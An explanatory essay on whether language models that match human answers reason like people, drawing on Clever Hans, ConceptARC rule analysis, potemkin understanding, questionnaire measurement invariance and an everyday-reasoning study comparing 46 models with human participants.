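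A model that closely matches people on every question in a test may still differ from them on other questions. GPT-4o mini's moral ratings closely followed people's on the original scenarios, but not after Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each one.

The human score also depends on the test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve puzzles made of coloured grids, warns that its averages show how online workers typically do at a given rate of pay. Paying only for correct answers or setting a tighter time limit might have changed the score.

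### People's own shortcuts

The argument also assumes that people share one way of reaching an answer. But people often disagree about the answer, as SNLI's annotators did, and even those who agree may highlight different words.

People also take shortcuts. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that adults who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. If people reach some answers by a shortcut, a model that uses the same shortcut is human-like in that respect, even if the shortcut isn't good reasoning.

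### When a match is evidence

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and an official study in 1904 concluded that its abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching people's faces to see when to stop tapping. Mitchell uses the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a December 2025 lecture, to urge AI researchers to test rival explanations.

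As long as the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could count and a horse that read faces would both tap the right number of times. Another thousand correct answers would not have told them apart. A model that may have learned a shortcut from artifacts presents the same problem. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model uses the text as a person would, and $S$ the hypothesis that it relies on a shortcut. After it matches the recorded label on one item, the odds between them are

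$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{match})}{P(S \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid H)}{P(\text{match} \mid S)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the match favours one hypothesis over the other. Suppose a human-like reader would match the label on 95% of ordinary items and a shortcut user on 93%. Suppose also that researchers edit some items so that the shortcut usually points to the wrong label, and that on these the human-like reader would match the label 85% of the time and the shortcut user 15%.

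| Item | Human-like reader matches (%) | Shortcut user matches (%) | A match favours | A mismatch favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 93 | human-like reading, 1.02 to 1 | the shortcut, 1.4 to 1 |
| Edited | 85 | 15 | human-like reading, 5.7 to 1 | the shortcut, 5.7 to 1 |

One match on an edited item is as much evidence for human-like reading as about 82 ordinary matches in a row. Even a human-like reader will miss some labels, and each miss is evidence against human-like reading. When misses are included, one edited item provides as much evidence, on average, as about 360 ordinary items. Suppose someone began by thinking the shortcut was four times as likely as human-like reading. After matches on two independent edited items, they would favour human-like reading by about 8 to 1.

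If a model reads like a human, 1,000 ordinary items would typically give odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of human-like reading. But that depends on knowing that a shortcut user would score 93%. If the shortcut user scored 95%, no number of ordinary items would distinguish it from a human-like reader. Evidence from edited items depends less on the shortcut user's exact score. Even if the shortcut user matched 25% of them instead of 15%, a match would still favour human-like reading by 3.4 to 1.

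The calculation treats the items as independent, but many edits of the same kind are not. After McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on pairs like those in HANS, its matches with human answers on HANS were little evidence of how it would handle other constructions.

Mitchell describes a test of this kind that used letter puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", for example, the solver has to make the analogous change to "pqrs". GPT-3 had beaten people on most of a set of analogy tests and come close on the rest. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then rewrote the letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

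An edit can also have side effects. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce, infants preferred the puppet from whichever scene had it. The original study's first author replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. A replication in 37 laboratories later found no significant preference for either puppet.

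### Correct answers from unintended rules

The odds above compare only two hypotheses. A model might pass the edited items by a third method that is neither the shortcut nor what people do.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for both the rule and the finished grid, and compared the models with people from an earlier study.

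In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the colours that occur least often and returning the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right answer.

| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
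| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

The rules suggest that o3 often solved the puzzles differently from people, although by accuracy alone it looks similar to them and slightly better.

The gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify the rules for about another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, people's figure would be about 26%. The models also received the colours as code numbers, which people could not have used because they saw pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the numerical version, but argue that earlier claims about human-like abstraction in models were based on high scores in this same format. In their view, a model's use of unintended rules therefore undermines those claims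 regardless of how people would have solved the numerical version.

A rule is also only the model's own account of how it reached its answer. In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the grid followed from the stated rule. This makes the rules more credible than a vague explanation, but a model could still produce a grid one way and then state a different rule that fits it. All three models are also now old.

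### Exams designed for people

Teachers infer a lot about what a student understands from a few exam answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

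They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and write $f^*$ for the correct one. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have, a good exam is a small set of questions $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

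In other words, no person can pass without understanding the concept. Models have their own set of possible interpretations, $\mathcal{F}_l$. If this set contains a misunderstanding that no person has but that gives the right answers on $S$, a model can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

They conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways. Their proof shows that this condition is enough, not that it is necessary. Suppose a model treated the syllable counts in a haiku as letter counts. No person makes that mistake, but any exam that asked for a haiku would expose it. To be valid, an exam only has to catch every misunderstanding a model might have. This is still difficult in practice, because nobody has a list of those misunderstandings.

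To find out whether potemkins occur, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

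Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give people the test, so we don't know how people would do. Some of the tasks seem hard for anyone, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. A reader could define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still disagree with the experts about whether a post shows it.

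In a second test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded its own answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. One question was about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude 3.5 correctly called them third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such disagreement as a misunderstanding, but many people who know what a third cousin is would also get one of two attempts wrong.

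Personality questionnaires provide a clearer case of a human test that doesn't transfer. A simple model of a person's answer to item $i$ is

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, such as extraversion, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects it, $\tau_i$ is the usual level of agreement and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, says that scores have the same meaning in two groups only if these relations are the same in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance.

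The relations can be very different in models. Questionnaires often include opposite items, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) reports earlier findings that the correlation between scores on the two kinds of item was −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The models apparently tended to agree or disagree regardless of an item's content. A model could therefore get the same total score as an extravert without having anything like the trait.

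However, *GYROval* also notes that a widely used index of human values fails the same requirement across countries, and that some researchers consider the strict version of the requirement excessive. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the method may also cause a poor fit, so a poor fit doesn't prove that a model lacks the trait.

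### What odd failures show

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that failures can mislead as much as successes, because what a system does on a particular occasion (its performance) may not reflect what it knows (its competence). This challenges the opposite argument, that a model can't be reasoning at all if it gives an answer no sensible person would give. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support.

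Firestone's examples come mostly from image recognition. Networks had confidently labelled some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels seem less absurd given that the networks had to choose from a fixed list and could not answer "grey bars on a swirly background". People agreed with the networks more often than chance when Zhou and Firestone gave them a few labels from the same list. DrQA was similarly restricted when its question was reduced to "did", so its high confidence may mean only that it scored one span much higher than the others.

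A fair test can also give machines the limitations people have. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues designed such changes to fool networks that viewed the picture through a simulated retina. The altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least when people saw the pictures only briefly.

Sometimes a difference in performance between people and networks remains after other explanations are ruled out. Nine image networks failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, staying at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone considers blurred vision, a restricted choice of answers and unsuitable pictures as explanations, finds that none of them accounts for the result, and accepts that these networks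 really lacked the ability.

Language models can also have abilities that their answers don't show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can track a character's false belief. A model trained only to predict text may not answer in the required format, yet still give the correct continuation a higher probability. When Beger and colleagues presented their puzzles as pictures, o3 produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, an error that has little to do with abstract reasoning.

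*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount models' successes and rarely to excuse their failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against comparing models with an idealised person who never makes mistakes.

But an excuse of this kind must be tested separately, because otherwise any failure could count as a slip. Someone who blames the answer format should change the format and see whether the answers improve. When a model gives the old answer to a reworded riddle, it has the same text and the same choice of answers as a person, so the failure is harder to blame on a constraint.

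### Everyday reasoning in people and 46 models

Studdiford and Lupyan tested the assumption that people's reasoning is free of such failures. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday events, each with a blank and two options. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Some problems asked for the outcome and others for the cause. They collected answers from 46 language models and 142 online participants, who each did 55 problems.

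People got only 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. They did somewhat better when the thing to the north was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object, such as a painting (58%), although turning around makes no difference in either case.

Other changes had a much larger effect. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people had to choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Most people (79%) correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when "stew" replaced "coffee".

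The models tended to be less accurate on the problems that people found hard. Accuracy for Gemma 4 12B, the model that best fitted people's answers, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy when averaged within 22 groups of problems. But averages hide differences between individual problems. On a separate set of problems that varied only in details like coffee and stew, the correlation was 0.40, so the model accounted for about 16% of the variation in human accuracy.

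Carelessness doesn't explain people's mistakes. When people in a second group got another look at the problems they had answered incorrectly, they often repeated the mistake and wrote a justification for it.

To find out what produced the human-like answers, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compute attention weights. They ran a model on one problem and replaced a single head's output with its output on a slightly different problem. They classed the head as mainly sensitive to the abstract relation if changing "north" to "south" affected the answer more than changing "painting" to "mountain", and as mainly sensitive to content if the reverse was true. When they switched off the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers soon stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstract heads did less harm than switching off random heads.

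Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They add that, by the standard critics apply to models, people would not really reason either. This is a good reply to anyone who treats sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that a model isn't reasoning.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. The researchers could switch off parts of the models but not parts of people, so the claim about people still depends on the inference in question, that similar answers have similar causes.

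Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy more than switching off random heads did. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect all later layers, and the random heads were not matched to them by layer. Some of the lost resemblance to people may therefore be due to general damage to the model.

"Stew" and "coffee" may also be relevant details. People heat stew on a stove, and a writer who mentions stew and a stove usually means that someone is heating the stew. A reader who answers "warmer" is supplying a missing step, which is often the right thing to do in conversation. The authors accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. The shared "mistakes" may partly show that people and models make similar guesses about what a writer meant.

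### Human-like reasoning and good reasoning

The most accurate models in this study resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and they avoided mistakes that people often made. Gemma 4 12B, the closest match to people, got only 61%, but it would be the better stand-in for human participants. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in one respect, since it wrote longer reasoning for the problems that people found harder.

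Correct answers are poor evidence of human-like reasoning because many different methods lead to them. Mistakes that a model shares with people can be more informative. Suppose a human-like system would 95% of the time give the answer that the stew gets warmer, and a system that applied the stated facts literally would give it 10% of the time. That answer then favours the human-like system by 9.5 to 1, even though the answer key marks it wrong.

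A model can also reason well from words that a person didn't use. A person might call the review "An hour's wait for cold soup in Larkfield" unfavourable because of the soup, and a model might do so because of the wait, and both are good reasons. A model that relies on "Larkfield" also differs from the person, but the place name is not a good reason to call the review unfavourable. Comparing the model's words with the person's reveals a difference in both cases but doesn't show that only the second is a fault.

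To tell them apart, researchers have to change the facts and see whether the answer remains correct. One of Gemini's rules for the grid puzzles depended on the order of the colours' code numbers, so renumbering the colours could change its answer even though the puzzle was the same. That rule is unreliable as well as unlike a person's, but other unhuman methods may be useful. Beger and colleagues give the example of finding new patterns in protein sequences, where the model doesn't need to work as a person would, though they think that models which work closely with people should share human concepts.

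In arithmetic and logic, researchers can check an answer without asking what most people would say, so they can test good reasoning and human-like reasoning separately. They can't fully separate the two with SNLI, because the correct label for each example is the one most annotators chose.
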